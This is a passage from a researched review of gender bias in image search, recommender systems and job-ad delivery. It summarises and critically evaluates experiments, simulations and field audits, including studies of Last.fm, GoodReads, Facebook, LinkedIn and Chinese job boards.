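But these choices were very different from real hiring. Participants had no CVs or interviews, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. They had to pick one of two photographs, so even a weak cue could determine their choice. They had also just said which gender was typical of the job and which was likely to be hired, and some may have chosen an applicant to match those answers. Vlasceanu and Amodio call the approach a "proof of concept" and note that real decisions are often more complex.

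### Stronger stereotypes

The mock pages gave researchers full control, but participants hadn't searched for anything themselves. In an experiment accompanying their 2024 count of online images, Guilbeault and colleagues had people use the real Google. In March 2022, 423 Americans each looked up 22 jobs from a list of 54, such as astronaut, poet and dietician. The researchers randomly assigned them to search Google Images for a picture or Google News for a written description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After uploading each result, participants rated a job on a slider from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

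The main outcome was how strongly participants rated a job as male or female. Ratings in either direction counted the same, so the outcome measures stereotyping in general rather than women's underrepresentation.

Ratings were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the other groups, a difference of 3 millimetres on a 10-centimetre slider. If ratings were read as shares of workers, this would be like thinking that women make up 32% of a job instead of 35%. Reading news text made no detectable difference compared with the control group. The effect of images was much larger for some jobs. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group, which is 15 millimetres closer to the female end of the slider.

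The pictures people uploaded were far more gendered than the texts, by 0.42 on a similar scale. Only about a seventh of that difference carried over into the ratings.

Participants then took an implicit association test, which infers mental associations from reaction times. They sorted words by pressing one of two keys. In some rounds, words for men shared a key with science words and words for women shared a key with arts words. Other rounds reversed the pairings. The score is the difference between a person's average times in the two kinds of round, divided by the spread of their times. It is positive if they are faster with the stereotypical pairing.

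The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, or about a tenth of that spread (p = 0.005). It scored only 0.05 higher than the text group, which could be chance (p = 0.09). When participants repeated the test three days later, only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Three days is the longest follow-up in any of these experiments, but the result is weak evidence of a lasting effect. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and Guilbeault and colleagues call these results "suggestive".

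### Beliefs about age

For their 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues used the same 54 jobs to test whether pictures affect beliefs about age. They had 459 Americans search Google Images, some for jobs and the rest for unrelated things. After each search, the participants estimated the average age of people in a job.

Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. But participants chose the pictures themselves and were not randomly assigned to see a woman or a man. Someone who already thinks of graphic designers as young women may pick a matching picture and also give a low age.

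People who uploaded an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than the control group, and people who uploaded an image of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. These figures imply a gap of about 2.4 years, less than half the 5.46-year gap, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Another analysis accounted for what people believe without seeing any pictures. Control participants who thought a job was mostly female guessed a worker age 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. In the image group, the gap between people who uploaded pictures of women and people who uploaded pictures of men was 0.84 years wider, so the pictures may have added to an age gap that people already assumed.

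The abstract also reports an effect on hiring preferences, which the design can't establish. The evidence comes from control participants, who gave higher ideal hiring ages for jobs they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 jobs). These participants had not searched for jobs, so their answers can't show that searching changed anyone's preferences. The correlation could also reflect the jobs themselves, since a chief executive usually needs more years of experience than a fashion model.

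Both experiments repeated earlier ones by the same team, used nearly identical designs and got similar results. The results are therefore less likely to be due to chance, but any weakness in the design would affect both the original and the repeat. The parliament experiments by Rohrbach and colleagues are closer to an independent check, although they used different pictures and asked different questions.

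### Who notices the skew

People might discount a skewed page if they noticed the skew. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* with 281 people in Britain, the United States and India. They showed participants grids of nine Google pictures and asked which keywords would describe each grid. They later revealed the actual queries and asked how objective each set of results was, from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective). They counted any rating of 4 or lower as "not objective".

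| Query | Mostly pictured | Rated the results "not objective" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm person | Women | 33% |
| Smart person | Men | 25% |
| Anxious person | Women | 21% |
| Aggressive person | Men | 21% |
| Hot air balloon | (no gender) | 10% |

No more than a third of participants objected to any one set. A tenth of participants objected even to the balloons, so some of the other objections probably had nothing to do with gender either.

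Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire measuring hostile sexism, which is open antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism, a favourable but restrictive view that confines women to traditional roles. After adjusting for age, gender, country and experience, the odds of rating the "smart person" results as not objective were about 54% lower for each extra point of benevolent sexism, and about 40% lower for the "warm person" results.

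Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that sexist people are less likely to recognise gender bias in image search, but this claim is broader than their results support. Benevolent sexism made no detectable difference for the queries "aggressive person" or "anxious person", and hostile sexism made no detectable difference for any query. This part of the study is also correlational, because the researchers could not assign people to be sexist, so another attitude that accompanies benevolent sexism could explain the result.

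One result does fit that interpretation. People who correctly guessed the queries "smart person" and "warm person" from the pictures scored higher on both kinds of sexism. Someone who immediately thinks of the word "smart" when shown a grid of men would see nothing odd in the grid.

A skewed page of search results can seem better to users than a balanced one. Kay and colleagues asked participants how well a page of pictures matched the job they had searched for. Participants gave higher ratings to pages with more men for male-dominated jobs and more women for female-dominated jobs. A search company that relies on user satisfaction would therefore have little reason to correct the skew.

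In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) varied the share of women and of people of colour in image results for jobs, and asked people what they thought of the job and whether they felt they would belong in it. The answers depended on the pictures and on the viewer's own race and gender. Most of these experiments report an average over all participants, which could hide a stronger effect on people whose race or gender is missing from the results.

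### From one page to lasting effects

Vlasceanu and Amodio describe a cycle in which an unequal society produces skewed results, the results shape people's decisions, and the decisions keep society unequal. They found that inequality and skewed results are correlated, and they have experimental evidence that skewed results affect hypothetical choices. These studies did not measure whether such choices change who gets a job.

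Each experiment also tested a single session. Kay and colleagues suggest that small shifts could add up, citing cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to television gradually shapes what viewers believe about the world. That is plausible, but repetition does not mean that beliefs can drift without limit. Suppose each page moves a person's estimate 7% of the way towards the share of women it shows, and nothing pulls the estimate back. For a job that is half women, with pages that always show 45%, the estimate would be:

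after *n* pages: 45 + 5 × 0.93ⁿ

The estimate would fall from 50% to about 47.4% after ten pages and would never go below 45%. In this model, a mild skew in the results can only produce a mild error. In practice, colleagues, films and news reports would also raise or lower the estimate. The danger is greater when results are far from reality and people have few other sources of information, as with the wigmakers.

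This reasoning applies only to estimates of how many women do a job. A teenager who sees few women in search results for engineers may lose interest even if she guesses the percentage correctly. A single page of results seen at the wrong moment could affect her more than the average suggests.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who answers the same question about women just before and just after seeing a page full of men can easily work out the purpose. Kay and colleagues made this less likely by using a two-week gap and extra questions, and they found one of the smallest effects.

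The choice of searches also limits the findings. *Perceptions in Pixels* points out that earlier work on image search relies on queries picked by researchers, such as job names. People who rarely search for pictures of engineers will rarely see the gender skew in those results, even if it would affect them strongly.

Only a search company could easily run a convincing test of lasting harm, which would randomly assign users to see balanced or ordinary results for months and then compare the jobs they applied for or the people they hired.

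## Recommender systems: analyses of user records and simulations

A recommender system gives each user a different list, and outsiders can't see most of those lists. This makes recommenders harder to audit than image search, where most people who look up "engineer" get much the same pictures and an auditor can count the women in them. Researchers therefore usually train their own recommender on a public record of what people played, read or rated, and study the lists it produces.

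Researchers analyse user records to test whether women get less accurate suggestions than men do, and whether recommenders show songs and books by women less often, or lower in the list, than those by men.

### How collaborative filtering works

Most recommenders in these studies use collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users chose. If Anna has played artists A, B and C, and Ben has played A, B, C and D, the system suggests D to Anna. A second version compares items instead of users, and treats two artists as similar if the same users play both.

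A third version, matrix factorisation, describes every user and every artist by a list of numbers and predicts interest by multiplying the two lists together:

predicted interest = *u*₁ × *a*₁ + *u*₂ × *a*₂ + … + *u*ₖ × *a*ₖ

Here the *u*s are the user's numbers and the *a*s are the artist's. Alternating least squares (ALS), a common way to find these numbers, adjusts the users' numbers while holding the artists' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats until the predictions fit the record.

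None of these methods requires data on users' gender, but if women and men tend to play different artists, what users play will partly reveal their gender.

### Whether women get less accurate recommendations

Researchers measure accuracy by hiding some of the items each user chose, training the recommender on the rest, and checking how high it ranks the hidden items. They then average the scores separately for women and men.

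A recommender can do worse for women simply by favouring popular items. Suppose a film site has 720 male and 280 female users. Half of the men and 10% of the women like film A, while 10% of the men and 60% of the women like film B. Film A has 388 fans and film B has 240, so a recommender that shows everyone the most popular film will pick A, which suits 50% of the men but only 10% of the women. The mix of users is similar to that in MovieLens 1M, a collection of film ratings that researchers often use, where about 28% of users are women.

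An early paper, *The demographics of cool popularity and recommender performance for different groups*, found that several collaborative filtering methods were more accurate for the dominant demographic groups. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, also found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in two sets of user records from different domains. Larger groups did not always get more accurate recommendations, so a shortage of women in the data can't fully explain the differences.

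Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the comparison on MovieLens 1M and on Last.fm 360K, a collection of music listening records. Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men. How much a person had used the service and how popular their choices were also strongly predicted accuracy, and both varied between demographic groups.

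Part of the gap between women and men may therefore come from their habits. A recommender has more data on someone with 500 plays than on someone with 50, so if the women in a dataset have shorter records, they will get worse suggestions even from a system that treats women and men with equal records the same. The remedy would then be to handle short records and unusual tastes better, and adding more women to the data might do little.

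A gap that is statistically significant among hundreds of thousands of listeners may still be too small to matter. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that the hidden-item test favors recommenders that suggest popular items, because those items are more likely to be among the hidden ones. If a recommender suggests an obscure song that a woman would have loved but never came across, the test counts the suggestion as a mistake.

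### Measuring exposure

Studies of creators often weight each place in the list by its exposure. A common formula is:

exposure at rank *r* = 1 / log₂(*r* + 1)

Take a list of five songs, with women's songs in third and fifth place:

| Rank | Artist | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 1.00 |
| 2 | man | 0.63 |
| 3 | woman | 0.50 |
| 4 | man | 0.43 |
| 5 | woman | 0.39 |

Women have two of the five songs, or 40%, but only 0.89 of the 2.95 units of exposure, or 30%. The weights are a guess about how people read a list. If each place were weighted by 1 divided by its rank, as Rohrbach and colleagues did for news results, the women's share would be 23%.

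Researchers also use the logarithmic weights in nDCG, a measure of accuracy. It adds up the weights of the places where a user's hidden items appear, then divides by the highest possible total. Moving a hidden item from first to second place therefore lowers nDCG, even though the list contains the same items.

### Book authors

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2021) found that common collaborative filtering methods pass on to their recommendations at least some of each reader's tendency to choose female or male authors. According to a 2019 preprint of the study, they took records from Amazon, GoodReads and BookCrossing, an online reading community, and looked up the book authors' genders in library catalogues. They sampled 1,000 readers from each collection and produced 50 recommendations per reader.

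The table gives the share of books written by women among books whose author's gender was known. The recommendations come from four algorithms that treated every book in a reader's record as one the reader liked.

| Collection | Books in the collection | Average reader's books | Recommendations (lowest to highest algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30.6% | 39.4% | 36.5% to 40.1% |
| BookCrossing | 40.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% to 45.4% |
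| GoodReads | 37.7% | 44.8% | 42.2% to 49.1% |

On average, the share of books by women in these recommenders' suggestions was within about five percentage points of the share in what people already read, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Women also wrote a larger share of the recommended books than of the books in the Library of Congress, where they wrote 22.7%.

Averages can hide what happens to individual readers, so Ekstrand and Kluver also estimated how closely each reader's recommendations followed that reader's record:

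log-odds of a woman in the recommendations = *b* + *s* × log-odds of a woman in the reader's record

If *s* is 1 and *b* is 0, the recommendations have the same share of books by women as the reader's record. If *s* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, someone whose books are 80% by women (odds of 4 to 1) gets recommendations that are 67% by women (odds of 2 to 1), and someone whose books are 20% by women gets 33%. Most of the algorithms in the table had an *s* above 0.5, so their recommendations reflected much of each reader's preference.

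The results were worse for women when the algorithms learned from star ratings. On GoodReads, women wrote 45.3% of the average reader's books, but only 40.0% and 36.4% of the books that two of these algorithms recommended. These versions were far less accurate, so a company would have little reason to use them. The lowest figure in the study, 28.6%, came from ALS trained on BookCrossing ratings, which recommended only 69 different books in total to 1,000 readers. The preprint's discussion describes matrix factorisation as consistently much more biased towards men than its input, but the published figures support that only for this one failed recommender.

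Balancing the lists reduced accuracy only a little. The researchers went down each list and, at each position, picked the highest-ranked book that would not make the gender imbalance worse. This lowered accuracy by 1.7% to 8.0% for the algorithms in the table. When they instead matched each reader's own mix of male and female authors, accuracy fell by at most 4.2% and in one case rose slightly.

All these shares exclude most of the books, because the researchers could not establish the author's gender for about 71% of the Amazon books and 65% of the GoodReads books. They don't know whether women wrote a larger share of the excluded books, so they decline to say whether women are over- or underrepresented.

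### Musicians

Music starts from a larger imbalance. Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, used two collections from Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to. They took artists' genders from the online encyclopaedia MusicBrainz and classified bands by the majority of their members. Men were about 82% of the artists and more than 70% of the listeners. The researchers measured how far recommendations depart from past listening:

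bias disparity = (share of recommendations − share of past listening) / share of past listening

If women's share falls from 20% of a group's listening to 18% of its recommendations, the disparity is −10% for women and +2.5% for men, whose share rises from 80% to 82%. Both shares change by two percentage points, but the disparity is four times as large for women because the change is divided by a smaller starting share.

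All four methods shifted recommendations towards men. Recommending the most popular artists to everyone produced the largest shift, and the two collaborative filtering methods produced the smallest. Popularity helps to explain the shift, since women were about 18% of the less-played artists but 13% to 16% of the most-played fifth.

Shakespeare and colleagues then repeated the test with listeners for whom more than 60% of the artists they played were women. The shift reversed in women's favor, which suggests that the algorithms amplify whatever majority exists in a group's listening and have no built-in bias toward men. However, this test included only about 100 listeners in one collection and 400 in the other, so the reversal benefits few people.

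The design also limits what the test can show about the discovery of new artists. The researchers drew each list of five recommendations from ten artists that the user had already played but that were left out of the training data. A real service mostly recommends artists the listener has never heard, and the shift could be larger or smaller for those.

*Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) used the same two Last.fm collections but only solo artists. In the larger one, women made up 25.26% of what people had played and 25.44% of the artists ALS recommended, so there was practically no shift. Excluding bands matters because most of the top male acts in these collections, such as Radiohead and the Beatles, are bands. Without them, the most-popular list contained more women (32%) than people's listening did, the opposite of what Shakespeare and colleagues found.

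Women had a quarter of the places in the recommendation lists, but the first woman appeared at position 7.8 on average, compared with 1.6 for the first man. In randomly ordered lists, the first woman appeared at position 4.3. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that exposure is unbalanced.

That conclusion is right for many listeners, but the average doesn't show that ALS ranks women lower than their listeners would want. If every list contained 25% women in random order, the first would appear in fourth place on average (1 / 0.25 = 4). Now suppose half the listeners get lists with 40% women and half get lists with 10%. Women still have 25% of the places overall, but the average place of the first woman is:

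(1 / 0.40 + 1 / 0.10) / 2 = (2.5 + 10) / 2 = 6.25

The average rises because some people listen almost only to men, even though no list puts women lower than chance would. The figures for men fit this explanation. The first man appeared slightly later than in random lists, in place 1.6 instead of 1.3, whereas he should appear earlier if ALS simply pushed women down. This suggests that some lists open with several women and many others with a long run of men. People who get the second kind of list and look only at the top few places still see practically no female artists.

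### A simulated feedback loop

Ferraro and colleagues simulated what happens when people act on recommendations and the system learns from the result, which a single set of recommendations can't show. They also simulated a rule for moving women up the list, based on interviews with nine musicians, seven men and two women. All nine wanted services to promote female artists, but several warned against a sudden change that might drive listeners away.

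The simulation worked as follows:

1. Train ALS on the listening record and produce a ranked list of artists for each user.
2. Move every male artist down by λ places and sort the list again. With λ = 7, a man in fourth place drops to eleventh, behind a woman in tenth. With λ = 0, the list stays as it was.
3. Assume that each user plays all ten artists at the top of the new list, and add those plays to the record.
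4. Retrain ALS on the enlarged record and start again, for 20 rounds in all.

With λ = 7, the average positions of the first woman and the first man came close to balance over time. Women's share of the recommendations rose almost two percentage points above their share of past listening with λ = 7, and more than six points above it with λ = 20. The rule also had less to correct in later rounds, because ALS itself began to recommend more women once the record contained more plays of women.

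Larger values of λ reduced accuracy more. Averaged over the rounds, nDCG fell by 2.2% for λ = 5, 4.9% for λ = 7, 6.7% for λ = 10 and 15.0% for λ = 20. The researchers describe λ = 7 as a good balance. It balanced the genders more in rank than in number, since women's share stayed around 27%, far from the half that some of the musicians had asked for.

Step 3 largely guarantees that the rule succeeds, because the simulated users play everything the system puts in the top ten. Every woman it promotes therefore gains a play from every user who sees her. A real listener might skip her, and the system would then learn to rank her lower. The simulation shows that ALS can learn a new pattern from new plays, but it does not show that real listeners would play the promoted artists.

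Bauer and Ferraro (2023), in *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, tried other rules in a similar simulation. Moving the highest-ranked woman to first place lowered nDCG, a measure of ranking accuracy, by 13% but hardly changed how many suitable artists were in the top ten. Alternating women and men gave an even split but lowered ranking accuracy more. Under every rule, and with none, the first woman's position and women's share stayed roughly stable over the 20 rounds. The feedback loop therefore preserved the gap between women and men but did not widen it, although the term often suggests runaway growth.

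### Ranking rules and listeners' choices

Listeners who prefer men might undo the effect of a re-ranking rule over time. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, tested this with Last.fm records from 2013 to 2020, covering 78,021 users and 187,471 solo artists, about 22% of them women. They ran ALS and another form of matrix factorisation for five rounds with four kinds of simulated listener:

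- listeners who play all ten recommended artists
- listeners who play each of the ten with a probability of one half
- listeners who work down the list, play each artist with a probability of one half, and have a 30% chance of stopping after each one
- listeners who do the same but are 10% more likely to play men

The researchers combined the types of listener with several ranking rules, including λ = 5 and λ = 7. Women's exposure depended heavily on the ranking rule and hardly at all on the type of listener. Exposure was closest to an even split with λ = 7. Moving a single woman to first place raised women's overall exposure more than FA\*IR, an established method, did. FA\*IR adds women only where their number falls significantly below a target of half, and a significance test rarely detects a shortage in the first few places, where exposure is greatest.

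Exposure was also concentrated among a smaller fraction of female artists than of male artists. FA\*IR did best on this measure and closed much of the gap. A service that judged its rule only by women's total exposure could therefore promote the same few female stars to everyone.

Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the recommender matters more than its users, but the contest was uneven. A preference of 10% is weak compared with a rule that moves every man down seven places. The simulated listeners could also choose only from the ten artists in front of them, and those who worked down the list did not choose much. By the rules above, such a listener would play on average:

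0.5 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁹) ≈ 1.6 artists per round

That makes about eight plays in five rounds, added to a record of at least 15 artists and often far more. Such a small addition could hardly change the recommendations, whatever the listener preferred. The researchers plan to test more heavily biased listeners.

### Old records and live services

These music studies depend on a few collections from one website, Last.fm. The smaller collection dates from autumn 2008, and its listeners were mostly men from Western countries. Streaming services now also use the sound of a song, editors' playlists and much other information that the simulations leave out, so the size of a gap in the 2008 data is weak evidence of the gap on any service today.

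Old records also can't show what people would have chosen from a different list. Someone may never have played a female artist because they dislike her music or because nobody suggested it. The accuracy test treats both cases as a lack of interest, so it probably overstates how much promoting women worsens recommendations.

Evidence from live services is rarer. Ferraro and colleagues cite a 2020 field study of Spotify by Avriel Epps-Darling and colleagues, which found that when recommendations included more tracks by women, people later played more music by women when choosing for themselves. This is stronger support for the assumption behind the simulations than simulated listeners could provide. Shakespeare and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of Spotify's playlists by Luis Aguiar and colleagues, which adjusted for past success and the type of song and found some evidence of bias both for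 and against female artists.

Research on newer recommenders built on LLMs has rarely focused on social bias against creators, according to a survey by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*. They list many studies of how a user's stated gender changes their recommendations, the subject of the swap tests described earlier. They attribute the lack of work on creators to missing data, since services and public datasets seldom record a creator's gender.

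### Whether mirroring past choices is bias

Whether these recommenders are biased depends on the baseline. Women made up 25.4% of the solo artists ALS recommended, and women wrote 49.1% of the GoodReads books from the algorithm that recommended the most women. The table compares both figures with three possible baselines.

| Baseline | Gap for music | Gap for books |
|---|---|---|
| What users had already chosen | +0.2 points | +4.3 points |
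| Artists or books in the collection | +2.2 points | +11.4 points |
| Half and half | −24.6 points | −0.9 points |

The musicians Ferraro and colleagues interviewed mostly objected to steering listeners towards particular genres, but all of them wanted services to give women more exposure. One saw no contradiction, saying "It is impossible to be impartial" because every list influences people. Another argued that an artist's gender has little to do with whether a listener will enjoy a song, so a service can balance artists by gender without ignoring anyone's taste.

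The case for mirroring is that people use a recommender to find things they like, and their own choices are the best available evidence of what they like. Someone who plays mostly heavy metal will get mostly male artists, and replacing half of them with women from other genres would serve that listener poorly. By this standard, the shift towards men that Shakespeare and colleagues measured is a fault, but the near-perfect match in *Break the Loop* is not.

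Radio stations, record labels and earlier recommendations all influenced what people heard, so their past choices reflect more than taste. The Spotify result also suggests that listeners' choices change when the recommendations do. A recommender that reproduces past choices keeps those influences in place, even if it adds no bias of its own. Modest re-ranking reduced measured accuracy by only a few per cent, so a service can't easily argue that giving women more exposure would harm its listeners. It would still have to test the change on real listeners, because the accuracy figures are based on what people played before the recommendations changed.

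## Field tests, official rulings and user complaints about job ads and social feeds

Outsiders can test how a live platform handles current job ads, which a recommender trained on old listening records can't show. They can buy ads and read the platform's report on who saw them, or open accounts as job seekers and record what appears. Research groups have tested job ads in both ways, and a campaign group's tests led to rulings against Facebook's owner, Meta, in two countries.

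### How a platform chooses who sees an ad

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on Facebook into ad creation and ad delivery. During ad creation, the advertiser supplies the text, picture and link, describes a target audience, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as getting as many views or clicks as possible. Facebook controls delivery. Whenever someone loads a page with room for an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person.

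The highest bid does not always win. Facebook ranks ads by "total value", which combines the bid with a prediction of how people will respond and a rating of the ad's quality and relevance. Leaving quality aside, a simplified version is:

value of showing the ad = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Suppose a garage bids $1 per click for an ad seeking mechanics, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Showing the ad is then worth 2 cents to the platform if the viewer is a man and 1 cent if the viewer is a woman. If a rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for every viewer, the garage wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. A two-to-one difference in predicted clicks therefore produces an entirely male audience. Real auctions have many rivals, so the split is usually less extreme.

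Prices can have the same effect even when predicted clicks don't differ. Suppose the platform expects 1.5% of both women and men to click, so the garage's ad is worth 1.5 cents for either. If a clothes shop will pay 1 cent to reach a man and 2 cents to reach a woman, the garage again reaches only men, although it asked for both.

An ad's audience can also be mostly male because the advertiser targeted men, because more men were online that day, or because the platform favours people with the right qualifications. The field studies differ mainly in how many of these explanations they rule out.

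### Executive jobs and science careers

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) simulated 1,000 users and randomly set half to "female" and half to "male" on Google's Ad Settings page. Each simulated user visited 100 employment websites and then collected the Google ads on the *Times of India* site. Ads from a career coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs appeared 1,852 times for the simulated men and 318 times for the simulated women.

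The researchers trained a classifier on the ads shown to 900 of the simulated users. It correctly identified the gender setting of 93% of the other 100, which would almost never happen by chance. The software assigned gender at random and the users otherwise behaved alike, so the gender setting must have caused the difference in ads. The simulated users never clicked on ads, so the difference could not have come from their clicks.

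Datta and colleagues could not tell who was responsible. The coaching service might have targeted men, Google's system might have predicted more clicks from men, or other advertisers might have outbid the service for women. Only one of their five gender experiments found a significant difference, and that difference came mostly from two ads from the same service. When they repeated the experiment two months later, the ads appeared only 48 times, always to simulated men, and the overall difference was no longer significant. The study shows that this kind of skew occurred, but not how common it was.

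In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) looked for the cause. They worked with a small website that ran a Facebook ad offering information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ad targeted women and men aged 18 and over in 191 countries. The table is calculated from their totals.

| Age | Times shown to men for every 100 times shown to women | Clicks per 10,000 showings, men | Clicks per 10,000 showings, women |
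|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 115 | 15 | 18 |
| 25–34 | 134 | 13 | 15 |
| 35–44 | 145 | 12 | 17 |
| 45–54 | 137 | 13 | 18 |
| 55–64 | 119 | 15 | 21 |
| 65+ | 125 | 16 | 21 |

Facebook showed the ad to men more often than to women in every age group, although women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap had no detectable link with women's education or employment in a country, which counts against the idea that the system had learned local prejudices.

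Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that price was the most likely explanation. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, or about 13 cents higher among people aged 25 to 34. The website had set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would lose more of the auctions for women. In data from an online retailer, women were more likely than men to continue towards a purchase after clicking on an ad, which may explain why they cost more to reach.

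Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because they did not vary the price themselves. The higher click rate also doesn't prove that women in general were more interested. If women cost more to reach, the ad may have won auctions only for the women Facebook considered most likely to click, which would raise the click rate among women who saw it.

The researchers then tried to remedy this with a separate campaign for each gender. Facebook rejected it because its rules, citing US anti-discrimination law, did not let employment ads exclude women or men. The rule was meant to stop employers from excluding women, but it also prevented the researchers from paying extra to reach women.

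Similar ads on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also reached men more often. On Instagram, women received only about one in seven showings, but men were twice as likely to click. Predicted clicks could therefore explain part of the gap on Instagram, even if they don't explain the one on Facebook.

### Budgets and nearly invisible pictures

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. Only the budget differed, so this is stronger evidence than Lambrecht and Tucker's that the cost of reaching women can skew an audience.

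They then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the ad. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was more than 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender split reversed within an hour. Click rates had not changed noticeably, so users' reactions were unlikely to have caused the reversal.

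Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was sorting the pictures automatically by making stereotypically male and female pictures about 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the image data were still in the file. In a test aimed at all US users, the audience was 58% male for the "male" squares and 44% male for the "female" squares. Viewers could not have caused this difference, because they could not see the pictures. Software must have read the files and predicted who would be interested.

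Finally, they advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, targeting the same audience at the same time with the same bidding strategy. The audience reached was about 90% male for the lumber job ads and 85% female for the supermarket cashier ads. Audiences also differed by race, and the taxi company ads' audience was 75% Black. All the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so neither targeting nor the price of reaching women can explain why their audiences differed.

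A platform could still argue that it was showing job ads to qualified people. If more men than women in the audience had worked in forestry, an ad for lumberjacks might reach mostly men for a legitimate reason.

### Pairs of jobs with similar requirements

US employment law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job truly requires, so a platform could argue in court that qualifications justify showing a job ad to more men or more women. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this argument in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of real jobs that needed similar qualifications but came from employers or industries with different shares of women.

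| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

The figures for the sales jobs are for the industries, not the two companies. Imana and colleagues ran both ads in each pair at the same time and aimed them at the same audience. Anyone qualified to deliver pizzas is probably qualified to deliver groceries, so if the ads were shown preferentially to qualified people, both should reach similar audiences.

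On Facebook, the gender split differed significantly between the paired ads in all nine trials, three for each pair, and always in the same direction as in the existing workforces. For example, women made up a larger share of the audience for Instacart than for Domino's. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to respond, so they repeated the tests with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of three trials for each pair. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore contributed to the skew but was not its only cause.

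Men and women who are equally qualified for a job may not be equally interested in it. More women than men might want to work for Instacart, perhaps because of the hours, and Facebook might have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues argue that even a correct prediction would not justify the skew, because interest is not a qualification. Acting on the prediction would also keep the Domino's ad from women who would have liked to drive for the company.

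On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference. The ninth was barely significant, and nine tests of an unbiased system would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. But the LinkedIn trials were too small to rule out a modest skew. In one driver trial, women made up 49% of the identifiable audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. At that sample size, only a gap of more than about 6.5 points would have been significant.

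LinkedIn also did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers uploaded lists of only men from half of North Carolina's counties and only women from the other half, then inferred gender from the county where each ad appeared. LinkedIn withheld the county when very few people there had seen an ad, so the researchers could not infer gender for 31% to 44% of showings in one set of trials.

The Facebook results are striking because the company had already agreed to restrict its use of gender. According to ProPublica, a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups created a special portal for job, housing and credit ads, where the algorithm could not consider gender or age when finding audiences. An ad for truck drivers placed through the portal still reached an audience that was 87% male, though the employer had no preference. One ad is weak evidence, but Imana and colleagues' trials are stronger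 because they took place in 2021, after the settlement, and compared matched pairs of ads declared as job ads. Evidently, the algorithm can still skew audiences by gender using information that correlates with it, such as the pages people like.

### Chinese job boards

Job boards recommend vacancies based on a profile that states the user's experience and preferred occupation. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, audited four of China's largest boards between July 2020 and April 2021. They created 2,240 fictitious profiles in pairs that were identical except for gender and a matching first name. Because both profiles in a pair listed the same qualifications, desired job and city, the researchers did not have to estimate who was qualified.

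The job boards showed 87.6% of the ads to both men and women. Among the remaining 12.4%, the jobs shown only to women paid about 1.5% less than those shown only to men and asked for about two months' less experience. Averaged over all recommendations, the pay difference is about 0.2%, or less than 400 yuan a year on an average advertised salary of about 206,000 yuan.

Differences in wording were larger. Jobs shown only to women more often asked for patience, carefulness or a particular appearance, while those shown only to men more often mentioned leadership and work under pressure. Across all recommendations, the jobs recommended to women contained 0.07 standard deviations more stereotypically female wording. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Kuhn report a gap of 0.58 standard deviations for the jobs shown to only one member of a pair. The two figures agree because 12.4% of 0.58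 is about 0.07.

The gaps appeared as soon as the profiles went live, before the fictitious job seekers had clicked on anything or any recruiter had seen the profiles. The boards must therefore have used the stated gender, or possibly the first name, to match profiles to jobs, which Chinese law permits. Over the next few weeks, the job seekers applied to the jobs the boards recommended, and only the gap in stereotypically female wording grew.

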